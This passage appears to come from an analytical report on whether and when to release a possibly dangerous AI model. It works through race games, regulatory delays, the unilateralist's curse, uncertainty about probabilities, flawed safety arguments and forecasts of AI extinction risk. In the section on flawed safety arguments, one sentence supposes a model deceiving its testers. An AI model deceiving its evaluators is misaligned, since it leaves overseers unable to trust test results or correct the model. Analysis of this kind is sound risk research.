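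Accelerating improves a country's prospects in the race by *g* = (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), whatever its rival does. If the rival is accelerating, the country suffers the loss *c* either way, so *c* doesn't affect its choice, as with Tan. If the rival is holding back, the country suffers *c* only if it accelerates, so mutual restraint is stable if *c* is greater than *g*.

For illustration, let *A* be 100, *B* be 0 and *x* be 20%, so that *g* is 30. The table gives one country's expected payoffs.

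| Shared loss *c* | Own choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Hold back | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | Accelerate | 60 | 30 |
| 50 | Hold back | 50 | −30 |
| 50 | Accelerate | 30 | 0 |

If the loss is 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. If the loss is 50, each country does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

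Tan considers only the last column. A country that is unsure what its rival will do should hold back if the chance that the rival also holds back is greater than *g*/*c*. This threshold is 60% for a loss of 50 and 10% for a loss of 300. The larger the loss, the less sure the country needs to be that its rival will hold back, but if it is certain that the rival will race, no loss is large enough to justify holding back.

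Other writers have reached similar conclusions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, and *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the chance of doom above which mutual restraint is stable. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. With the proportions of the running example, it is about 0.1%, the same as the break-even probability, because a country that trusts its rival to hold back faces the original choice between releasing and never releasing. Making it worse to lose the race doesn't change the threshold, but it does increase the trust a country needs.

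To trust each other, countries need a way to show that they are keeping an agreement, so Abraham and colleagues recommend verification. They also study a version in which countries choose their pace repeatedly until AGI arrives. The threat of a race in later rounds can then deter cheating, provided that the other side would notice it, that AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and that steady progress brings greater benefits in the meantime than racing. Tan warns that although monitoring lets a country relax if it sees that its rival is far behind, it may backfire near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

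Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries agree about the danger, and that the danger is no greater when both accelerate than when only one does. If each country's acceleration added its own risk, a country that held back would reduce the danger even if its rival raced. The same was true in the running example when the two models had unrelated flaws.

### Making everyone wait

A regulator with authority over all the developers could make trust unnecessary by imposing the same delay on each of them. Qi finds that a uniform delay can go wrong. In his model, two firms improve their systems over time, and the one that releases first gets more than half of the market. This advantage makes the firms release earlier than would be best for society, even if the first doesn't get the whole market.

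Suppose two firms would both release in month 12, and a regulator then requires them to wait three months between announcing a finished system and releasing it. If they have to stop development when they announce, they announce in month 9 and still release in month 12, so the public gets the system on the same date with three months less safety work. A minimum safety standard works better in the model because a firm can't meet it by announcing early.

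The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed, and its result depends on development stopping at the announcement. The paper also leaves out anything the regulator might discover during the wait. A review that could reject a dangerous system would work more like a safety standard. But the result identifies a real weakness in a fixed waiting period, because firms may make up the time by shortening their own safety work.

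### The unilateralist's curse

Too many releases can happen even when no one is selfish or competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If the members judge the action independently, whether it happens depends on the most optimistic member's judgment. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

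If each of *N* developers has an independent chance *e* of wrongly judging a release to be safe, the chance that at least one of them releases is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*.

If each developer independently has a 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 10% with one developer, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The chance rises even if no developer is biased or careless. The same thing happens at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. It can also happen to someone deciding alone, who picks the best-looking of several options and is then disappointed, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

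In the running example, if the model is dangerous and each of nine other developers has a 10% chance of releasing an equivalent during the delay, *r* is 61%. Waiting is then worth about 59, still more than the 50 from releasing now, but much less than the 90 it would be worth if nobody else could release.

The chance of a mistaken release depends heavily on how independent the developers' errors are. Developers who use the same tests and read the same research will tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors coincided completely, the chance would stay at 10% however many developers there were.

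### Remedies and their costs

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. The simplest way is to share evidence and try to agree. But developers may not know who else is in the same position, the evidence may be dangerous to share, and well-informed people often still disagree.

A developer can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. It estimates what the release would be worth if every other developer had considered it and decided against it, and releases only if that estimate is still favourable. In the paper's numerical example, the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. In a group of two, each person should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and in a group of four, only if it exceeds 1. To set this threshold, a developer needs to know roughly how many others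 there are and how large their errors tend to be, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually make the calculation.

The remaining approach is to let the group decide, whatever each member privately believes. With ten independent developers and an error rate of 10%, the chance that a majority wrongly votes for release is only about 0.015%. This improvement also disappears if they all make the same mistake. It is unclear who should vote, since a model could harm many more people than the few able to release it. If developers defer to national law instead, the most permissive country may decide for everyone. Voluntary agreement has worked at least once. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

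The main drawback of these remedies is that they also stop people who are right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from dissenters opposed by most of their contemporaries, though they suspect that people remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, lists beneficial dissenters such as the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It argues that social pressure already discourages unusual action, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should point to specific harms. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker for releases like the one in the running example, where the specific harm is known and a single mistake could do far more harm than most dissenters ever risked.

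Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the curse matters most where no later stage will catch a mistake. Armstrong lists rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and future AI belongs to all three. In contrast, a researcher who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. By the same reasoning, a developer should worry more about the curse before publishing a model's weights than before a restricted release that it can still withdraw.

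The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If ten bodies must approve a release, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it. Giving more regulators a veto therefore reduces the chance of a mistaken release but increases the chance that they block a safe model.

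## What uncertainty about a probability changes

The running example puts the chance of danger at 0.05%, but no real developer would know the figure so exactly. Some of its advisers might think the danger negligible and others serious. For a single decision judged by expected value, this uncertainty doesn't support either side of a dispute over a release, although supporters say that nobody has shown the danger to be real and opponents say that nobody should take a risk they can't measure.

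### Why the mean decides a single release

The value of releasing now, 100 − 100,100*p*, is linear in *p*, which means that its graph is a straight line. A developer unsure of *p* can therefore average the candidate probabilities first, or work out the value under each and average those values, and the answer is the same:

E[100 − 100,100*p*] = 100 − 100,100 × E[*p*].

Here E[*p*] is the mean probability, the average of the candidate probabilities weighted by their credibility. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be zero or 0.1%. Releasing now is worth 100 if *p* is zero and about 0 if *p* is 0.1%. The average is 50, the same as if *p* were known to be 0.05%. Uncertainty about the probability is therefore not in itself a reason for or against release.

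Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, reached the same conclusion using nuclear power plant failures as his example. He treated uncertainty about a probability as uncertainty about a "definitive" number that a person would adopt as their probability if they learned it. Until then, they must use its mean as their probability of any single event to be consistent. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) applies the same constraint to anyone who assigns probabilities to probabilities.

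The result applies to any plan that the developer fixes in advance. For example, delaying and then releasing no matter what happens is worth 90 − 100,090*p*, which is also linear in *p*. The result doesn't make the mean trustworthy, since flawed estimates have a flawed mean, and it doesn't apply to people who reject expected value in favour of a rule that penalises ambiguity.

### Three views of the same risk

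Suppose the 0.05% in the running example is a weighted average of three views. The developer has 90% credence (degree of belief) that the chance of danger is 1 in 100,000, 9.6% that it is 1 in 1,000, and 0.4% that it is 1 in 10.

| Chance of danger | Credence | Contribution to the mean | Value of releasing now if this view is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 0.0009% | +99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.6% | 0.0096% | about 0 |
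| 1 in 10 | 0.4% | 0.04% | −9,910 |
| All three together | 100% | 0.0505% | +49 |

The median probability, weighting each view by the developer's credence in it, is 1 in 100,000. That is a hundredth of the break-even probability, so a developer who went by the median would see almost no case for caution. But about four fifths of the mean comes from the view the developer finds least credible. If better evidence lowered the majority view's estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the mean would fall only from 0.0505% to 0.0497%.

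Small changes in the weight of the worst view matter far more. Raising it from 0.4% to 1%, and lowering the middle view's weight to 9%, more than doubles the mean probability of catastrophe, to 0.11%. Releasing now is then worth about −10, so never releasing would be better. This switch happens once the worst view's weight reaches about 0.9%. Two people could therefore agree on all the payoffs and that the model is almost certainly harmless, but disagree about releasing it because one gives slightly more weight to the worst view, which they both reject.

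### Room for learning

The spread of views does matter if the developer can find out which view is right before deciding. As with Bernanke's urns, a developer whose 0.05% estimate is an average of rival guesses has more to learn than one whose 0.05% estimate rests on long experience.

Suppose a delay will reveal which of the three views is right. The developer will release only if the probability of catastrophe turns out to be 1 in 100,000. There is a 90% chance of that, and the delayed release would then be worth 89, so waiting is worth about 80, compared with 49 for releasing now.

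Learning the right probability is still worth less than learning whether this particular model is dangerous. Howard shows that, in general, knowing whether an event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its definitive probability. In the running example, a perfect test made waiting worth 90 rather than 80. A developer who learns only which view is right still takes a small risk under the most optimistic view, and under the 1-in-1,000 view it gives up a model that is almost certainly safe.

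A probability can be split into a spread of views even when there is nothing to learn. Anyone can describe a fair coin as having a 50% chance of being certain to land heads and a 50% chance of being certain to land tails, but no research before the toss will show which is true. A developer that cites its uncertainty as a reason to wait should be able to say what evidence would distinguish between the views. In this example, the evidence should mainly concern the 1-in-10 view, because ruling it out would cut the mean to about 0.01% even if the developer learned nothing about the other two.

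### Repeated risks

The spread also matters when the same unknown probability applies again and again. Suppose an industry makes 1,000 releases, all with the same chance of catastrophe, and the three views describe what people believe about that chance. The probability of getting through all of them without a catastrophe is

0.9 × 0.99999^1,000 + 0.096 × 0.999^1,000 + 0.004 × 0.9^1,000,

or about 93%. If each release instead carried its own independent risk of 0.05%, the probability would be only about 61%.

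| Number of releases | No catastrophe, one shared unknown probability | No catastrophe, independent risks of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.95% | 99.95% |
| 100 | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 0.7% |

The gap follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The chance of surviving *n* releases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a single release this is a straight line, so the spread makes no difference. For two or more it is convex. With two releases, the effect is exactly the variance of *p*, a standard measure of spread:

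E[(1 − *p*)²] = (1 − E[*p*])² + Var(*p*).

The expected number of catastrophes is the same in both columns of the table, about 0.5 in 1,000 releases. So if every catastrophe did separate damage of 100,000, the total expected loss would also be the same, and the mean would again be enough. With a shared probability, however, the catastrophes bunch together. There would be about a hundred if the 1-in-10 view is right, and probably none if the 1-in-100,000 view is right. This spread makes the series less dangerous on average if the world can suffer the loss only once.

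The same mathematics appears in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a paper on how artificial agents should value future rewards that they may not survive to collect. If an agent knows the hazard rate, its chance of survival falls exponentially with time. If it doesn't, its chance of survival is an average of exponential curves, which falls more slowly later on. The paper reports a 1998 result by Sozou for one common pattern of uncertainty, in which higher hazard rates are exponentially less likely. With a mean hazard rate of *k*, the chance of surviving to time *t* is then hyperbolic, 1/(1 + *kt*). At a mean rate of 0.05% per release, that gives a 17% chance of surviving 10,000 releases, compared with 0.7% if the rate is known to be 0.05%. The three views give 81%, because so much of their weight is on a very small risk. Even with the mean fixed, the chance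 of long-run survival depends heavily on how probability is distributed across the possible rates.

Each release without a catastrophe lowers the estimated risk of the next one, because it is evidence against the most pessimistic view. After 20 such releases, the credence in the 1-in-10 view falls from 0.4% to 0.05%, and the mean risk of the next release falls from 0.05% to about 0.015%. This reasoning holds only if the releases share one underlying risk and any harm appears promptly. A run of harmless small models may be weak evidence about a much more capable one. Collecting the evidence is also risky, since the chance of a catastrophe during those 20 releases is 0.6%, as estimated before the first release.

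Bad news has a much larger effect. After a single catastrophe, the mean risk of the next release would jump from 0.05% to about 8%, because it would be strong evidence for the 1-in-10 view. Howard found the same effect in his nuclear example, where one plant's failure can greatly raise the probability that another plant in its group will fail. Uncertainty about a shared probability therefore makes both long quiet runs and repeated disasters more likely. The chance that two releases would both go wrong is about 1 in 25,000 with the three views, but only 1 in 4 million if the risks are independent.

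### The dispute over "Dissolving" AI risk

Some writers have argued that the spread should change the headline probability. The best-known example is *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a Future Fund contest on the chance that an out-of-control artificial general intelligence would cause a catastrophe. The essay's best estimate is about 1.6%, compared with 15% from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund.

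Its method follows a model by Joe Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe happens only if six steps all occur. Its author asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given that the earlier ones had occurred. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7%. The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each multiplying one randomly chosen answer for each step. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or higher. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the simulated risks.

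The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The essay takes the geometric mean of the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) and converts the result back into a probability. This gives very low estimates much more influence than an ordinary average does.

The essay is right that multiplying uncertain probabilities produces many low results. One very low probability makes the whole product low, and the others can't make up for it because none can exceed 100%. If two steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 13%. But their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same result as averaging each step to 50% and multiplying. When the steps are independent, uncertainty about them skews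 the results without lowering the mean.

Critics in online discussion of the essay objected that its simulations had an arithmetic mean of 9.65%, and that this was the overall chance of catastrophe they implied. They were right, because a 5% chance of being in a world where the risk is at least 50% adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall chance, which is already more than 1.6%.

The essay took its method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems likely to contain many civilisations although people have detected none. The method makes sense there because the average number of other civilisations is a poor guide to the chance that any exist. If a coin toss decided whether the universe had ten billion of them or none, the average would be five billion, yet seeing none would be no surprise. A chance of catastrophe, however, is already a probability.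 If a coin toss decided whether the risk was 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss would be 18%.

Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between one person's answers to different steps. If one person answers 90% to both steps in the example above and another answers 10% to both, their own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%, whereas mixing their answers gives an average of 25%. The essay acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to such correlations. When its author instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean rose from just under 10% to about 17%, and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

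The essay itself puts less weight on the 1.6% than on the spread, and says that "means are misleading". It recommends spending much more on finding out whether the world is low-risk or high-risk, since each calls for a different strategy. That advice is sound for the same reason that a developer holding the three views should wait to learn which is right. It supports doing research before deciding, but someone who has to decide today still needs the arithmetic mean.

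### Which average suits a release decision

Applied to the three views, the choice of average matters even more than it did in the essay.

| Summary | Original weights | Value of releasing now | Worst view raised to 1% | Value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.001% | +99 | 0.001% | +99 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0016% | +98 | 0.0017% | +98 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0505% | +49 | 0.11% | −10 |

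The change that reverses the decision barely moves the median or the geometric mean. An online essay, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for using the arithmetic mean because probabilities are the right scale for decisions. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.) It also argues that the arithmetic mean is clearly correct when one of several models is right and nobody knows which, as is the case with the three views.

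Its other main objection is that geometric averages of probabilities may not sum to 100%. Suppose three experts consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different outcome 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of an outcome depends on whether the experts were also asked about the other two.

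But the geometric mean has a good record in forecasting. On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, it had an average squared error of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. One likely reason is that a forecaster who gives an extreme answer often knows something the others don't, and the arithmetic mean barely changes when one forecast moves from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million.

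This record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. The Metaculus forecasts ranged only from 1% to 99%, and mistakes about tiny probabilities barely change the squared error. If the true chance of danger is 0.05%, a forecast of 0.0016% raises the expected squared error by less than 0.000001. In the running example, the same mistake overstates the value of releasing now by about 49.

A developer might also use both methods. It could take the geometric mean of forecasts from experts who have all weighed the same evidence and treat the result as one view. It could then take the arithmetic mean across rival views to make the decision. Neither average is right if the experts hold separate evidence. Suppose everyone starts at 0.05%, and two teams working independently each find something that raises their estimate to 0.08%. Any average of the two is 0.08%, which is below break-even. But each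 finding multiplied the odds by 1.6, so together they raise the chance of danger to about 0.13%, and the developer shouldn't release.

The arithmetic mean also has a weakness, because one careless high estimate can dominate it. A commenter on the essay against log odds gave the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. If a developer gave ten advisers equal weight, any one of them could likewise block the release by saying 1 in 10, since the mean would then be at least 1%, ten times the break-even probability. The remedy is to weight each view by the evidence behind it. In the lottery, anyone can count the tickets and give the tenth person's estimate no weight. A developer considering a new kind of model has no such count, and has to decide on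 other grounds whether the 1-in-10 view deserves a weight of 0.4%, 1% or zero.

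## Errors in estimates of small probabilities

When developers can't use past cases to estimate the chance that a release is dangerous, they usually rely on a safety report. The report contains an argument, based on theory, calculations or test results, that the chance is very small. If the argument contains a mistake, the true chance could be much larger than the report's figure.

### When the safety argument may be flawed

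Suppose a report on the model in the running example puts the chance of danger at one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. No argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The overall chance is then

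P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 5% chance of danger, the total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005.

The total probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.05%, the figure used in the running example and 500 times the report's estimate. At this probability, releasing now is worth about 50, whereas the report's estimate implies almost 100. Nearly all of the 0.05% comes from the second term, so the total would still be about 0.05% if the same argument had produced an estimate of one in a billion.

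A second, independent argument would help much more. If each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000, and the total falls to about 0.0006%. The improvement is smaller if the two arguments rely on the same theory or data, since one mistake could undermine both.

Ord and colleagues start with retractions to judge how common flawed papers are. One study of biomedical papers found that journals had retracted about six in 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than that, because journals retract a paper only after someone notices the problem.

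An estimate can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, in the model that applies it, or in the calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats its interior. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics but omitted one form of lithium's contribution from their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. These cases illustrate how experts make mistakes, but they are famous because they went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

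### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists who studied the question concluded that there was no significant risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they never published a probability, but one of them put it below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. A figure that small is almost no guide to the overall risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

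The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

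The physicists had more than one argument. Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have exposed the Earth to the same danger. If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument is needed only if the earlier ones fail, so the whole case is considerably stronger than any one of them.

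Expert reviewers missed an important flaw in the safety analysis of an earlier American accelerator. The analysis put one of the risks at less than two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The accelerator had been running for five years when two researchers noticed that the analysis gave too much weight to the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. They corrected the argument and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

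### Where the 5% comes from

The result depends heavily on the chance of danger if the argument is flawed, which is also the hardest number to estimate. The table below varies only this number, keeping the report's figure of one in a million and the 1% chance of a flaw.

| Chance of danger if the argument is flawed | Total chance of danger | Value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.0006% | +99 |
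| 1% | 0.01% | +90 |
| 5% | 0.05% | +50 |
| 20% | 0.2% | −100 |

A sensible starting point is what the developer believed before it read the report, because it should return to that belief if the argument turns out to be worthless. A figure of 5% then means that, before anyone had made a case for safety, the developer thought one such model in 20 would be dangerous. A developer that thought it was one in 2,000 should use the top row, and a flaw in the argument would add little risk.

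The developer may need to adjust this starting point. If it counts every mistake as a flaw, it should lower the danger it assigns to a flawed argument, because many of those flaws are harmless, like the one in the American accelerator's analysis. It should assign more danger if the cause of the flaw is itself a warning sign. For example, an argument based on tests fails if the model deceived its testers, and a model that does this is more likely to be dangerous than an average one.

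The developer therefore still needs judgement to use the formula. It shows that the developer should spend less effort on refining the one-in-a-million estimate and more on finding flaws and working out their consequences.

### Why errors near zero are lopsided

Ord and colleagues argue that unknown flaws can make an estimate too high as easily as too low when the probability is middling, but not when it is tiny. An estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but it can be too low by almost 100 percentage points. The reverse holds near certainty, so doubts about an argument that disaster is almost inevitable should lower the estimate.

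The imbalance remains even if the estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Suppose the developer's best guess is 0.05%, and the true probability is equally likely to be 0.005% or 0.5%. The mean is about 0.25%, five times the guess, and releasing now is worth about −150. But if the 0.05% is already a mean of the candidate probabilities, raising it would count the same uncertainty twice.

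The imbalance also doesn't justify picking a large number out of caution. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a "humility bias" in people who know little about an event. Someone asked about a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years may feel it's arrogant to be 99% sure it won't happen, and so answer 5%. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, or 700 times lower. The 5% for a flawed safety argument could easily be inflated by the same bias.

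### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

Let the true values of several options be *μ*₁, *μ*₂ and so on, and let the estimates be *V*₁, *V*₂ and so on. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero. Call the option with the highest estimate *c*, for chosen, and the option with the highest true value *b*, for best. By definition, *V*c is at least as high as *V*b, and *μ*c is at most as high as *μ*b. Therefore

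*V*c − *μ*c ≥ *V*b − *μ*b.

The right-hand side averages zero, because which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates. The left-hand side is the disappointment, so the disappointment averages at least zero. This average is positive whenever the errors could lead to a wrong choice.

If three options have the same true value and the errors follow a normal distribution, the average disappointment is 85% of the errors' standard deviation. With ten options it is 154%, a figure Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Disappointment is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, but the reduction is less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction raised the figure from 22% to 54% for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart.

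The curse can make a release look too safe. Suppose a developer has ten candidate models, each with a 0.12% chance of being dangerous, so that releasing any of them would be worth about −20. The developer's estimates of that chance are unbiased but rough, and each is equally likely to be 0.06% or 0.18%. There is a 99.9% chance that at least one model is estimated at 0.06%. The developer picks that model and believes that releasing it is worth +40.

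A developer with only one model faces the same problem, because it still has to choose whether to release it. It releases the model if it estimates the risk at 0.06% and holds it back if it estimates 0.18%, so it releases the model only when it has underestimated the danger.

The curse can also make a precaution look more useful than it is. Suppose a regulator is considering ten precautions that each cost 10 and would prevent an expected loss of 8. If each estimate of the benefit is equally likely to be 4 or 12, the regulator will almost certainly find a precaution that seems to gain 2 but actually loses 2. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, raises the same doubt about a donor who has read that a project to reduce risks from AI has an astronomical expected value. Anyone who picks the most alarming catastrophe from a long list of possible ones should expect to have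 overestimated it.

Errors that all options share do less harm to the choice. If the assessments of all ten models relied on the same wrong assumption, they would all be too low or all too high. Choosing the model with the lowest estimate would leave that error in place but add no further bias.

### Shrinking estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such options before analysing this one. If both the true values and the errors follow normal distributions, the revised estimate is

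*w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior mean, with *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *σ*²).

Here *τ*² is the variance of the true values and *σ*² is the variance of the errors. A noisier estimate moves further towards the prior mean. Suppose the developer has found that the chance of danger averages 0.12% and varies between models about as much as the developer's assessments err. The weight *w* is then one half, and an assessment of 0.06% becomes 0.09%. With this adjustment, releasing that model is worth about 10 rather than 40.

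Choosing by the revised estimates removes the disappointment. Each revised estimate is the average true value of an option given everything the analysis found, so the true value of whichever option is chosen matches its revised estimate on average.

Shrinking estimates toward the average can also change which option is best. Suppose similar precautions prevent an expected loss of 5 on average, and an analyst estimates that a speculative new one would prevent 60. If the errors in such estimates have nine times the variance of the true benefits, the estimate of 60 shrinks to 10.5. A well-tested precaution with a measured benefit of 14 would then be the better choice.

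Ben-Haim notes that the difficulty is finding the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an online article, shows that the guarantee fails if the prior is wrong. People usually assume too wide a range of true values, so they shrink their estimates too little and some disappointment remains. For a new kind of AI model, even the direction in which to shrink the estimate is disputed. One adviser might shrink it towards the record of ordinary software, which has never caused a catastrophe on this scale, and another towards the fears of AI researchers.

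The article also describes a remedy that needs no prior, which is to use one set of estimates to make the choice and another to value it. A developer could pick the most promising of its ten models and have a separate team assess it from scratch. The second assessment would average 0.12%, the true figure. But if the developer kept ordering new assessments until one came out low, the bias would return.

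### Three ways to justify a probability

Some critics think that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are too poor to correct. A forecaster has three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of them works for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

A forecaster can estimate an event's probability from past cases, as a car insurer does. This requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

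The forecaster can also reason from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. There is no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

A forecaster may have only personal judgement and a good record on other questions to support an estimate of a small probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives an estimate below 1%. To be 95% sure that the other would score better, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

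Published estimates of extinction risk may be too high. People who believe AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Scoring rules can also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, whereas exaggerating a tiny risk barely worsens the score.

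Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development based on such numbers. They argue that a democratic state owes the people it restricts a justification that reasonable people couldn't reject. They prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they prefer forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effects on jobs.

Molly Hickman, who works for Metaculus, replied that people who avoid numbers and call a risk "negligible" are still estimating it, but with a word that different people understand differently. She argues that forecasts help track how opinion changes. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some news articles still said it wouldn't happen. She also thinks that forecasters who are repeatedly right about the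 pace of AI progress deserve more trust about its dangers.

Her Ukraine example doesn't answer the argument about track records, because forecasters gave the invasion a 34% chance, far higher than one in 2,000. Her first point is stronger. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, similarly argues that decision-makers have to work with rough and contested probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. In the running example, a developer that releases the model is acting as if the chance of danger is below 0.1%, whether or not it writes a number down.

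Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies with their own decisions, so their objection has more force against a regulator's ban than against a developer's choice to wait. Even against a ban, its force depends largely on who has to justify their position. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on those who want to restrict AI, but one could equally place it on the developer, since a release exposes other people to a risk they haven't agreed to.

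### How far forecasters disagree

In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them said 1% or less. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds, according to the tournament's report. A follow-up study attributed much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

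The institute also surveyed college graduates and found that the wording of the question mattered more than expertise. The table gives median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100, as titotal reports them.

| Group | Form of the answer | From any cause | From AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates | Percentage | 5% | 2% |
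| College graduates | "1 in X", after examples of rare events | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The survey's examples included a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. These examples may have led people to give tiny numbers, but asking for a percentage may equally lead them to give numbers above 1%. Titotal also shows a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranged from one in 100 billion to one in ten.

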